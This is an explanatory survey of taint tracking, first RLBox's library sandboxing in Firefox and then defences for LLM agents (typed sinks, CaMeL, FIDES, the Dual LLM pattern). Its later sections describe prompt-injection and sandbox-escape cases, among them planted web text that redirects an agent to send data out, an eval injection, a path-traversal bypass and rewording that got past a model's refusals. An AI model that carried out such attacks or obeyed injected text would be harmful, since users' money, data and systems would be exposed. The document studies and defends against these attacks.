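In 2020, Narayan and colleagues tested a version of Firefox 57 with six isolated libraries: libjpeg-turbo and libpng for images, libvpx and libtheora for video, libvorbis for audio, and zlib for decompressing web pages. The browser put images from different sites into different sandboxes, so a malicious image from one site could not tamper with an image from another.

The team tried two kinds of isolation. In software-based fault isolation, the library runs in the same process as Firefox, and a special compiler adds instructions that keep the library's memory accesses inside the sandbox. In process isolation, the library runs as a separate operating-system process and shares some memory with Firefox. The team loaded 11 websites from an earlier study of Chrome and took the median of ten runs.

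| | Software isolation | Process isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in page-load time | 3% | 13% |
| Increase in peak memory | 25% | 18% |
| Time for one empty call into the library | 0.22 µs | 0.47 or 7.4 µs |
| Memory per sandbox | 1.6 MB | 2.4 MB |

An ordinary function call took 0.02 µs on the same machine. Process isolation has two call times because a waiting process can either keep checking for work, which is fast but occupies a processor core, or sleep until the other process wakes it. The test version switched between the two and reserved one of its two cores for sandboxes. A simpler version that always slept and reserved no core increased page-load time by 167%. The extra memory is temporary under both kinds of isolation, because Firefox can delete a sandbox once the content is decoded.

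Page-load time leaves out much of the time that isolation adds to image decoding, because Firefox decodes images in the background and may report a page as loaded before decoding has finished. Narayan and colleagues therefore timed the decoders separately. Most JPEGs took 23–32% longer to decode with software isolation. The most heavily compressed ones took about 80% longer with software isolation and 140% longer with process isolation, but the difference was always under 1.5 milliseconds.

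Almost none of this overhead comes from the labels. When the team rendered images using sandboxed libraries with and without RLBox's checks, the times differed by less than 1%.

Isolation can slow a program more if it calls the isolated library constantly. The team also sandboxed a library that the Apache web server uses to convert Markdown, a simple text format, into web pages. Throughput fell by 27%, from 940 requests per second to 684.

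### Programmer effort

Narayan and colleagues report that porting a library took a little over two days and added about 180 lines of code on average. The time average covers only four of the six libraries, which took one to three days each. The team gives no times for the JPEG and PNG decoders, which it ported while still building RLBox. Those ports were also the largest, with Firefox's JPEG code growing from 720 lines to 1,058 and its PNG code from 847 to 1,317. The code for each of the other libraries grew by at most 108 lines.

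RLBox automated much of the routine work. It generated 607 lines of code for passing data in and out of the sandboxes, converted pointers at 297 places and inserted 138 pointer checks. It also found 100 places where Firefox needed to validate data. Many of these needed the same check, so the team wrote only 35 validators, which averaged two to four lines each. The two image decoders accounted for 25 of the validators.

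The validators were short, but they were the hardest part of the work because writing them requires knowing what each library's data should look like.

### What Firefox has shipped

The 2020 measurements are of a prototype. Its software isolation used Native Client, a toolkit that Google has since dropped in favour of WebAssembly. The version that Firefox later shipped uses WebAssembly instead and sandboxes different libraries.

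Graphite, which lays out text in certain complex fonts, was the first library to ship in a sandbox. The sandboxed version reached Linux users in Firefox 74 and Mac users in Firefox 75. Few websites use Graphite fonts, but Firefox has to support them, so any memory bug in the library threatened every user. In a test that laid out the same text ten times at different sizes, the sandbox increased the library's running time by 85% and slowed Firefox's font rendering by 50%, while peak memory rose by less than 1%. Narayan and colleagues judged that users wouldn't notice the slowdown, because waiting for the network and loading media take far more time.

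Garfinkel and colleagues explain that Firefox used the non-isolating sandbox on Windows because the WebAssembly compiler didn't fully support the platform at the time. According to Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021), Firefox 95 extended isolation to all supported desktop and mobile platforms for Graphite, Hunspell and Ogg. Firefox 96 added Expat and Woff2, and Firefox has since added SoundTouch.

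Firefox now isolates six libraries, none of which were among the six in the 2020 evaluation. Mozilla explained in 2021 that some components are poor candidates for isolation because they share too much memory with the rest of the browser or are too sensitive to delays. It didn't name them, but the description would fit image and video decoders.

Some builds of Firefox still don't isolate libraries. According to Searchfox, developers can turn isolation off, and builds for big-endian processors, which store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from most computers, use the non-isolating sandbox. In these builds, a compromised library can write anywhere in the process's memory.

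### What the guarantee assumes

Narayan and colleagues assume an attacker who uses a malicious media file to take complete control of a library inside its sandbox. In the prototype, a malicious JPEG could still change how other JPEGs from the same site looked, or leak their contents. Giving every image its own sandbox would have prevented this, but the team found the overhead too high.

RLBox confines the attacker to the sandbox only if four assumptions hold. The most demanding is that every validator is correct. Another is that Firefox's programmers don't deliberately work around the types. C++'s `reinterpret_cast`, which treats a piece of memory as if it had another type, lets a programmer strip the taint from a value. RLBox guards against common accidents, such as C++ automatically converting a tainted pointer to a plain one, but it cannot stop a programmer who intends to bypass it.

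The third assumption is that the sandbox works, but compilers that enforce WebAssembly's limits can have bugs. According to The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026), one such compiler, Cranelift, had two critical flaws that could let malicious code out of its sandbox. Mozilla's prototype used Cranelift, but Firefox 95 instead isolates these libraries with wasm2c, which translates WebAssembly into C for Firefox's usual compiler. A comparable flaw in wasm2c could also let malicious code out.

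RLBox does not protect against side channels, which reveal data indirectly, such as through how long an operation takes. Narayan and colleagues also exclude Spectre and similar attacks, which exploit instructions that a processor runs ahead of time and then discards. They argue that browsers already leak information between sites through side channels, so an attacker wouldn't need to break into a library to use one.

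### A "simple" flow discipline

Narayan and colleagues describe RLBox's rules as a "simple" form of information-flow control. RLBox has only two labels, the compiler checks each expression by its type, and the ban on branching means RLBox doesn't need a program-counter label.

RLBox does not provide noninterference, the guarantee that changing restricted inputs changes nothing outside the restriction. Firefox uses a decoder so that the decoder's output will affect what Firefox does. If libjpeg reports that an image is 200 pixels wide instead of 100, and the validator accepts both numbers, the library has changed trusted data, and Firefox allocates a larger buffer and draws a different picture.

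A library can also influence Firefox without going through a validator, for example by choosing when to make a callback or by returning an address that fails a run-time check, which stops the program.

Even a weaker theorem about memory safety would be hard to prove, because the proof would have to cover all the Firefox code that handles the library's data. Narayan and colleagues contrast RLBox with a formal model by Sammler and colleagues, which gives meaningful guarantees only if the whole application has been formally verified. RLBox instead relies on programmers to get each validator right separately. This is practical for a browser and helps programmers write safer code, but it doesn't prove that the code is safe.

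### Languages that enforce more

Other systems let programs branch on labelled data and track what the branch reveals. The best known is JFlow, a Java extension that Myers presented in 1999 and that later became Jif. Its compiler handles implicit flows with a program-counter label and tracks exceptions, because whether an operation fails can reveal its inputs. Programmers write labels mainly on fields and method signatures, and the compiler infers them for local variables. An existing Java program therefore needs new annotations and a different compiler.

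LIO, a Haskell library that Stefan, Russo and colleagues published in 2011, checks information flow at run time. (Stefan later helped create RLBox.) Each computation has a current label, which rises to cover everything the computation has read. Before any write, LIO checks that data with the current label may flow to the destination. This handles implicit flows because a program has to read a value before it can branch on it, and reading it restricts every later write. Programmers don't have to put labels in their types, but they have to use LIO's operations instead of Haskell's ordinary ones for code with outside effects. The approach is prone to label creep, which a program can limit by running part of its work separately and receiving a labelled result. The program's own label doesn't rise until it reads the result's contents.

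Two recent systems work with the ordinary Rust compiler. In Cocoon, which Lamba and colleagues published in 2024, a program can read a secret value only inside a marked block of code. The compiler rejects any block that could have effects visible outside it, such as changing a public variable, and the block's result stays secret. Code can therefore branch on a secret without leaking which branch it took. Programmers have to wrap secret values and mark both the blocks and the functions those blocks call. Lamba and colleagues added Cocoon to a Spotify client and parts of the Servo browser engine, and found that it lengthened compilation but didn't slow the programs down. Carapace, which Beardsley and colleagues published in 2025, extends the same approach to integrity and to labels that the program chooses at run time. They report that three existing applications needed relatively few changes.

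These techniques would let RLBox programmers postpone validation when both branches are harmless, but the programmers would still have to write validators. Jif, LIO, Cocoon and Carapace all need a way to relabel data, and none can determine whether a particular relabelling is wise.

### Bugs at the boundary

Later studies show how often code mishandles data from a component it shouldn't trust. In *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when developers isolate a component without changing the code around it. They built ConfFuzz, a tool that alters the data passing between two parts of a program and detects crashes. In 39 pairings of a program with one of its components, it found 629 potential vulnerabilities. Of these, 379 could let a malicious component attack the program using it, and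 the other 250 could let a malicious program attack a component meant to be protected, such as a cryptography library.

One of the bugs was in ImageMagick, an image-processing program. ImageMagick gives the library libghostscript a callback for delivering messages. The callback copies data using two addresses and a length that the library supplies, and checks none of them. libghostscript could therefore write arbitrary data into ImageMagick's memory, even from inside a sandbox. RLBox's tainted types are designed to catch this kind of mistake.

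Interfaces with more functions didn't tend to have more bugs. The complexity of the objects passed through them mattered more, and a handful of objects often accounted for most of an interface's problems. Lefeuvre and colleagues also found that fixing the bugs often meant redesigning part of the program as well as adding checks. They consider RLBox the most comprehensive of the existing defences, but note that it relies heavily on manual checks that may be wrong. They also found that private data can leak despite RLBox's ban on passing pointers, because an object that a program shares with a library may have unused bytes that still hold old data.

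Even software built around a sandbox can have such bugs. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard, 2025) describes tests of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. V8 keeps most JavaScript objects in a sandboxed region of memory, and its developers assume that an attacker may control all of it. The researchers' tool altered values as V8's trusted code read them from that region, and found 19 security bugs that let an attacker corrupt memory outside the sandbox.

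Several were double fetches, like the one in Firefox's JPEG code. In one case, V8 read an array's length, read its size again to allocate a buffer for a copy, and then sorted the copy using the first length. Suppose the array has 1,000 one-byte elements, and an attacker changes the size to 10 after the first read. V8 allocates 10 bytes and then sorts 1,000, corrupting 990 bytes of trusted memory beyond the buffer. Tainted types would have marked both reads as untrusted, but a validator that checked each number separately could have accepted both, because 1,000 and 10 are both reasonable array sizes.

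Another bug was invisible in the source code. V8 stored an index in the sandbox and used it on the next line. An optimising compiler would probably keep the index in a processor register, out of the attacker's reach. With optimisation turned off, the compiled code read the index back from the sandbox, where an attacker could have changed it in the meantime.

Bars and colleagues did not test RLBox, but they suggest their method would suit it. RLBox's types already mark where data crosses the boundary, so a testing tool could alter the data at those points.

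Mozilla has found at least one hole in Firefox's use of RLBox. Since 2021 it has paid researchers who can bypass the sandbox, even if they have no bug in the library inside it. In 2026, it searched the browser for security bugs with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, and other models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists a bug that allowed an escape from RLBox through a gap in the logic for verifying values as Firefox copies them out of the sandbox. The gap could have been in a validator or in RLBox's own copying code, and the compiler would miss a mistake in either.

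Deian Stefan, one of RLBox's creators, said in a UC San Diego news release that without such a type system it would be extremely difficult to make sure developers put "all the right checks in all the right places". There is much stronger evidence that developers put checks in the right places than that they wrote the right checks. In the six libraries of the 2020 evaluation, the compiler found 100 places where a programmer had to decide what Firefox could safely accept. But it would still have compiled the program if every validator had returned its input unchanged.

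## Can application code treat a model's output as tainted?

Tainted types are useful beyond sandboxed libraries. Garfinkel and colleagues suggest them for operating-system kernels, which have to act on data from programs they can't trust. An application that calls a language model similarly acts on text that an attacker may have influenced.

In some ways a model is easier to contain than libjpeg. It only returns text, so it can't write to the application's memory. The text also doesn't change after the application receives it, which rules out the double fetches that plagued Firefox's JPEG code. The software that loads the model can still have ordinary vulnerabilities. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for language models, that let a malicious model file run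 code while the library was loading it.

### A typed interface for the mail assistant

The sketch below applies RLBox's design to the mail assistant. It is an illustration in simplified C++, not an existing library.

```
// ILLUSTRATION ONLY
struct Invoice { string payee; int euros; };

// Source: whatever the model returns is tainted
tainted<Invoice> read_invoice(Model& model, string email);

// Sinks: each accepts only its own validated type
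void run_command(Command c);
Rows query_database(Query q);
void show_page(SafeHtml h);
void send_money(Payee to, Amount a);
void save_memory(Note n);
```

The function `read_invoice` asks the model to find the payee and the amount in an email, and puts the answer in a structure whose fields are still tainted. A programmer who tries to pay the bill directly gets an error:

```
tainted<Invoice> bill = read_invoice(model, email);
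send_money(bill.payee, bill.euros);
// error: expected Payee, got tainted<string>
```

Because `bill` is tainted, `bill.payee` has the type `tainted<string>`. The payment function needs a `Payee`, and the library provides no conversion from one to the other. The compiler rejects the call before the program has read a single email. To make the call compile, the programmer has to write two validators:

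```
Payee to = bill.payee.verify([&](string name) {
    return address_book.find_or_stop(name);
});
Amount a = bill.euros.verify([](int n) {
    return Amount::between_or_stop(1, 1000, n);
});
send_money(to, a);                // compiles
```

Suppose the stranger's email asks for 900 euros. The amount is within the limit, but the stranger isn't in the address book, so the program stops before it pays. If the stranger pretends to be the user's plumber and gives a false account number, the money goes to the real plumber, because the account number in a `Payee` comes from the address book. The stranger can still make the user pay the plumber 900 euros for work that never happened.

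RLBox's validators usually return ordinary C++ values, which the program can then use anywhere. The sketch is stricter, because text that is safe on a web page may be dangerous in a shell command. Each validator can rule out some harms at its own sink but not others:

| Sink | What the validator can require | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | A program from a short list, with arguments in a fixed format | The right program deletes the wrong file |
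| Database query | A query written by the developer, with blanks for values | The query fetches another customer's order |
| Web page | No scripts | The text is false |
| Payment | A known payee and a limited amount | The user doesn't owe the money |
| Memory | Fixed fields, such as a contact and a date | A false date misleads the assistant next week |

### Taint-style flaws in real agents

In a taint-style flaw, untrusted data reaches a dangerous function without an adequate check. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, give an example from a popular open-source agent. One of its tools searches documents, and in simplified form it contains these lines of Python:

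```
if "source_doc" in content:
    return eval(content.split(':')[1])
```

The function `eval` runs text as a program. If a user asks the agent to find documents with `source_doc:print(1)`, the model copies that phrase into the tool's argument, and the tool runs whatever follows the colon. An attacker can replace `print(1)` with code that takes over the server. If `content` were a tainted string and `eval` a typed sink, the tool's code would not compile.

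But many agents are written in Python, which doesn't enforce type annotations, so their developers would need a separate type checker or checks at run time.

Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz, a tool that writes requests in plain English, measures how close each one gets to a dangerous function, and rewrites the promising ones. They tested it on 20 open-source agents with web interfaces, whose code called dangerous functions in 828 places. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 14 of the agents. The team could exploit all 34, although 14 attacks needed extra text to get past the model's instructions or its refusals, and five had to escape a restricted environment for running code. Developers had often relied on a prompt where a check in code would have worked. For example, Microsoft's TaskWeaver told its model to reject requests that posed a security risk.

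The team also reviewed 83 of the places where AgentFuzz had found nothing. In 78 of them, users had no control over the data. Four had strict validators that worked, such as one that let only certain numbers reach `eval`. In the last, AgentFuzz had missed a flaw: the agent stored the attacker's text during one exchange and ran it during the next.

Looser validators fail. In 2026, He, Wang and colleagues, in *TaintP2X*, examined an add-on for the image-generation program ComfyUI that runs Python code written by a model. It rejects code containing forbidden names such as `eval` and `os`, but the list omitted `io.FileIO`, which can also write files. Another program, gpt-engineer, tried to keep a model's edits inside one folder by making sure that every file path began with `/tmp/repo/`. The researchers got the model to produce this path:

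```
/tmp/repo/../../root/hacked.txt
```

The path begins correctly, but each `..` moves up one folder, so the program wrote to `/root/hacked.txt`. The validator should have worked out the final location before checking it. Both programs had a validator in the right place, so tainted types would not have prevented either flaw.

TaintP2X, a tool by He and colleagues, scans source code and treats a model's output as tainted, much as the sketch does, unless the developer wrote the whole prompt in advance. They ran it on 4,772 popular repositories and reported 101 paths from a model's output to a dangerous function, in 75 projects. Of those paths, 74 led to functions that run code or commands and 15 to functions that read or write files. They reported 40 of the cases to developers, who had confirmed seven when the paper appeared.

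These flaws make up a small share of all security bugs in AI software. Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and found only 41 that needed a model to take part in the attack. Those 41 were unusually serious, with 21 rated critical. In 20 cases, the program ran code or an expression that the model produced. Another seven involved database queries, seven the model's choice of tools or arguments, four displaying its output, and three parsing it.

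Fixing these vulnerabilities is also hard. A good validator has to block the attack without breaking the feature. When Ma and colleagues had AI coding agents write patches, an average of 72.3% passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both.

### Searching for flows that types would record

Security researchers have mostly looked for these flaws after developers write the code. An early tool, LLMSmith, searches for chains of function calls that lead from a user's request to a dangerous function. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports its early results as 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks for building such software and flaws in 17 of 51 tested applications. But when Liu and colleagues ran LLMSmith on their 20 agents, it produced 332 false alarms and found 10 real flaws. It often flagged data that users couldn't control, and it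 didn't recognise validators.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. The study covered 446 security advisories published between late January and mid-May 2026. Two standard code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, detected 21.7% and 13.8% of the 217 most recent ones. Adding rules written for agents raised these rates to 66.8% and 75.1%. The test was lenient, since flagging anything in a file that the eventual fix changed counted as a detection. When the team checked 50 warnings about OpenClaw's current code, only six were correct. Many of the rules relied on a variable's name to infer whether an attacker could control it, whereas a tainted type would record this.

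Tainted types wouldn't help with every advisory. The largest group, with 77, concerned ways to bypass OpenClaw's checks on what a caller was allowed to do. Another 16 concerned incomplete lists of forbidden items, like the one in ComfyUI's add-on. Even with the new rules, the scanners detected at most half of these, because an incomplete list looks correct to anyone who doesn't know what it should contain.

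A typed sink also protects only the calls that go through it. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather tool whose code also reads a file of passwords and sends it to an outside server. The model receives only the tool's description, which mentions none of this, and the passwords never pass through the model. Tools that look harmless can also leak secrets in combination. In another example, a news tool keeps its access token in a dictionary that all the tools share, and a second tool uploads the whole dictionary when it saves the user's preferences.

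ACaM looks for such flows by analysing an agent's source code before it runs. It traces data between tools through shared variables, files and network connections, and separately tracks where secrets can go and what untrusted data can reach. It uses a language model when the meaning of the code matters, but the model's answers can't override what the analysis has already established. A validator never causes ACaM to lower a label, because whether a check is sufficient depends on where the data goes next.

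In 43 real agents, ACaM found 107 paths by which an attacker might run code and 16 that exposed passwords or other credentials. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 123 existed in the code. They also built attacks for ten of ACaM's findings, and all ten succeeded against agents using a small model with little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model from Anthropic, blocked the blunt attempts, but all ten attacks worked with subtler wording. The team didn't test larger models. A better model wouldn't stop two of the attacks, because they run the attacker's code as the agent loads a file, before the model has decided anything.

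### Typed sinks on the web

Browsers can already enforce typed sinks. In a cross-site scripting attack, an attacker gets a web page to run a malicious script, often by hiding it in text that the page displays. The page may assign that text to `innerHTML`, a property whose contents the browser interprets as web-page code. When a site turns on Trusted Types, the browser rejects ordinary strings assigned to `innerHTML` and requires a `TrustedHTML` value instead. Only a policy, a set of functions written by the site's developers, can create that value. *Trusted Types* (2022), a draft from the web standards body W3C, calls these values "non-spoofable".

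According to Website Spec, a reference site for web developers, Chrome and Edge have supported Trusted Types since 2020 and Safari since version 26. In February 2026 the feature reached Baseline, a status for features that work in all the major browsers. The standard has moved slowly, and W3C's *Trusted Types* (2024) was still a working draft.

RLBox marks data from an untrusted source, whereas Trusted Types treats every ordinary string as unsafe, regardless of source. The Trusted Types approach suits software built on models because model output can enter a program in many ways. He et al. began with a list of 97 functions that return model output, and still had to search each project for its developers' own wrappers around them. If a developer overlooks one of these sources, typed sinks produce an error instead of a security hole.

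An assistant that displays its replies in a browser can use Trusted Types for the `show_page` sink today. It still needs a good policy, because a policy can return its input unchanged, just as an RLBox validator can.

Parameterised database queries offer a similar protection. The developer writes the command and leaves blanks for values, and the database never interprets a value as part of the command. Santra and colleagues point out that a prompt has no such boundary between instructions and data. Therefore, no type can make an arbitrary email safe to put in a model's context.

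### Where a model differs from a decoder

The first difficulty is that a model returns open text, whereas libjpeg returns row numbers and sizes that Firefox can check. Of the two styles of validator used with RLBox, only the one that protects what the application needs also works for a model's output. For example, a payment limit protects the user whatever the model does. But a validator can't check an email summary for correctness, because no specification defines the correct summary. It can check the length and remove scripts, but the summary may still leave out the email's most important sentence.

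The second difficulty is more serious. Firefox knows what it will do with an image before libjpeg returns anything, but an agent lets the model decide what happens next. The program has to look at the model's reply to find out which tool to run, and RLBox's ban on branching forbids this:

```
if (reply.tool == "send_money") { ... }
// error: the comparison is tainted
```

If nobody can write this line, the agent can't use its tools. A programmer could get round the error with a validator that accepts any tool on the agent's list:

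```
Tool t = reply.tool.verify([](string name) {
    return known_tools.find_or_stop(name);
});
```

The program now compiles, but the validator checks only that the tool exists. If the stranger's email led the model to choose `send_money`, the validator still marks that choice as trusted.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes an attack of this sort among its test cases. An agent built with the AutoGen framework searches the web and then normally runs code. A planted search result says that a compliance rule requires the agent to submit its findings to an outside address first, and the agent calls the tool that sends them there. Both tools are on the agent's list.

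This is an implicit flow. RLBox doesn't need a program-counter label because it bans branching on tainted values. An agent has to branch on them, so a faithful version of the design needs the label. Everything the program does inside such a branch is then tainted.

As a result, taint spreads to almost everything. ACaM assumes that once any tool's output has tainted the context, the taint can reach every tool the model can call. Besides the 123 critical paths, it found 1,692 paths in the 43 agents through which outside text could reach the model and act as an instruction. Simpler approaches do worse. Santra and colleagues configured Pysa, an existing tool for tracing tainted data, to treat the model as a function that passes taint from input to output. On 14 agents with planted leaks, this change lowered Pysa's score for reconstructing the leaks from 0.34 to 0.23 out of 1, while ACaM scored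 0.98.

The typed sketch avoids the problem by using the model like a decoder. The program is already set to pay a bill when it calls `read_invoice`, and the model only fills in two values. This works for tasks that a developer can plan in advance, but it gives up the flexibility that makes people want an agent.

Types also don't limit how often something happens, so a program that makes a thousand valid calls passes every check in the sketch. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a search for requests that make agents use up their computing resources. The search found 36 flaws that allow this in 16 of 20 popular agents.

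### Is the model untrusted, or only what it reads?

The sketch taints everything the model returns, but the mail assistant in the first section tainted a reply only if the model had read something untrusted. The two rules defend against different threats. A single formula covers both, if the model has an integrity label of its own:

label(output) = label(model) ⊔ label(context)

If the model itself is labelled untrusted (U), every output is tainted, because the join of U with any label is U. RLBox treats libjpeg's output this way. For a language model, this rule covers hidden behaviour from training and ordinary mistakes as well as prompt injection. A compiler can enforce the rule because the output's label doesn't depend on what the model reads.

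If the model is trusted, its label is T, and its output has the same label as the context. Cai and colleagues assume the model is trusted. Their attacker can publish web pages, send emails and add entries to shared databases, but can't change the model, the developer's instructions or the software that runs the agent.

| What the model has read | Model untrusted | Model trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request to pay the plumber | U | T |
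| The same request and a stranger's email | U | U |
| A request from an anonymous visitor to a public website | U | U |

In the first row, trusting the model lets the assistant pay the plumber without a validator, because only the user has influenced the decision. But the label offers no protection if the model misreads the amount, or if someone trained it to send money to a thief. In the last row, trusting the model makes no difference. Liu and colleagues assume that any user of the agent could be an attacker, so the context is tainted from the start and every output is tainted either way.

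If a program trusts the model, the prompt also becomes a sink. Zhang and colleagues cite a flaw in OpenClaw, which copied the name of the user's working folder into the model's standing instructions, so anyone who could name that folder could add an instruction. The added instruction doesn't change the output's label if the program already treats every output as tainted. But a program that trusts the model has to label the folder name as untrusted, or it will trust an output that an attacker has influenced.

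Since these labels depend on what arrives, an agent that trusts its model has to track them at run time.

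## How do run-time labels keep untrusted text from steering tool calls?

Unlike the library calls that RLBox checks, an agent's tool calls don't exist until the model produces them. Kim and colleagues list this as one of the main differences between agents and traditional software, whose developers mostly fix the workflow in advance. Most designs therefore attach labels to data while the agent runs and check those labels just before each tool call.

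### One untrusted result taints the whole context

The simplest design keeps a single label for the entire context. In the version that Costa and colleagues give, the program around the model follows four rules:

1. When a message enters the context, the context's new label is the join of its old label and the message's label.
2. The model's next output gets the context's label. If the output is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument get that label.
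3. The program checks the labels against a policy and runs the call only if they satisfy it.
4. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool read.

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to summarise the morning's email, look up the bank balance and pay the plumber 120 euros. The policy requires trusted labels for payments but not for reading:

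| Event | Its label | Context afterwards | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | T | T | |
| The model calls `read_emails` | T | T | Yes |
| The emails arrive | U | U | |
| The model calls `read_balance` | U | U | Yes |
| The balance arrives | U | U | |
| The model calls `send_money` | U | U | No |

The program refuses the payment even though the user named the payee and amount, and no email mentioned the plumber. The program also treats the balance as untrusted, although it came from the bank, because the model asked for it after reading the emails.

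Every later payment in the same conversation also fails, because a join never lowers a label. This is the label creep that Sabelfeld and Myers described, and here a single email causes it. If the assistant had paid the plumber before opening the mailbox, the policy would have allowed everything.

### Two models and a variable name

One way to keep the context trusted is to keep untrusted text out of it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

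In Willison's example, the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller does so, without showing the email to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the answer as `$VAR2` and reports only that the summary is ready.
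5. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2` to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but the privileged model, which chooses the tools, never sees the email. It must not see the summary either, because the quarantined model may have copied the instruction into it. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

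Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and one programming mistake that exposes the privileged model to untrusted text undoes the protection. An attacker can also trick the user. A corrupted summary might ask the user to copy a block of encoded text into a website, and that text might contain the user's private email.

Two years later, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a further problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to read the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send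 it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The attacker can't influence which tools are called, but by changing this one argument can make the assistant send them Bob's document.

### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrives

Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

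```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", notes)
name    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
doc     = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=doc)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program one operation at a time and records which values each new value depends on. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. In CaMeL, these tags are called capabilities, but they work as labels. In most security research, a capability is something a program must have before it can perform an effect.

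Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function written in advance. The function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns a decision with a reason. In the example, `address` depends on `notes`, so it is untrusted. A policy for `send_email` could allow the call only if the recipient is a known contact or may already read the document. If the attacker has substituted an address, neither condition holds, and the interpreter can refuse the call or ask the user to approve it.

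A CaMeL program can contain branches that depend on untrusted data, so someone who writes to the meeting notes may influence which branch runs, but can't add a tool call that the program doesn't contain. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, a term from software security. RLBox makes a similar separation because the code that uses the data is also written before the data arrives, though by human programmers rather than a privileged model.

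The split also helps privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model receives the user's request but not the emails or documents. Extracting an address is easier than planning a task, so a smaller quarantined model could do it on the user's own computer. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading them.

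The 2025 evaluation of CaMeL used AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated email, banking and travel tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the result as the elimination of nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was substantially more secure than three other defences:

- Tool filtering removes the tools that a task doesn't need before the agent starts.
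- Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it.
- Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

Later work is less favourable to CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which no attack succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies gaps in CaMeL's taint tracking.

Because a CaMeL program is written before it runs, CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, can check the possible paths through it before any tool calls. For example, a company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that call, perhaps after a long investigation, but CaMeLoT can reject the program at the start and send it back to the model for repair.

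### FIDES: hiding only what would raise the label

Costa and colleagues developed a system called FIDES at Microsoft. It keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time, and adds variables to it. Unlike Willison's pattern, it doesn't hide every tool result. When a result arrives, FIDES goes through it as follows:

```
hide(value, label):
    if label may not flow to the context's label:
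        store value and label under a new name
        show the model only the name
    else if value is a list or a structure:
        apply hide to each part
    else:
        show the model the value
```

Suppose the context is trusted and the assistant fetches a list of bank transactions. The dates and amounts come from the bank and are trusted, but the description of each transaction is untrusted because the person who sent the money wrote it. The model sees the dates and amounts directly, but sees a variable name such as `#description_0` in place of each description. The context's label stays trusted because the untrusted text is stored in the variables.

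If the model uses a variable as an argument, FIDES replaces the name with the stored value just before the call, and the value keeps its own label. A call can then combine a trusted choice of tool, a trusted recipient and an untrusted message, whereas the simple design gives all three the same label.

The model can work with hidden text in two ways. It can call `query_llm`, which sends the variable to a quarantined model and stores the answer in another variable, or it can call `inspect`, which puts the contents into the context and raises the context's label. FIDES can also limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which a policy may treat less strictly than free text.

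### Three emails and a message

Costa and colleagues use the task of summarising the three newest emails and sending the summary as a Slack message. Let Ana be the recipient. In the simple design, the emails taint the context and the policy blocks the message. If the model uses `inspect` to read them, the same thing happens in FIDES. With the quarantined model, however, the context stays trusted throughout:

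| Call | What the privileged model receives | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_emails(number=3)` | `#read_emails_0` | T |
| `query_llm("Summarise", #read_emails_0)` | `#query_llm_0` | T |
| `send_message(to=Ana, message=#query_llm_0)` | A confirmation | T |

In the last call, the choice of tool and the recipient are trusted, but the message is untrusted. The policy determines whether FIDES sends the message.

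The full trusted-action policy would block this message because it requires the choice of tool and all the arguments to be trusted. A looser version, which checks only the choice of tool and the recipient, would let the message through. An instruction in one of the emails could still have caused the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which Ana would then receive.

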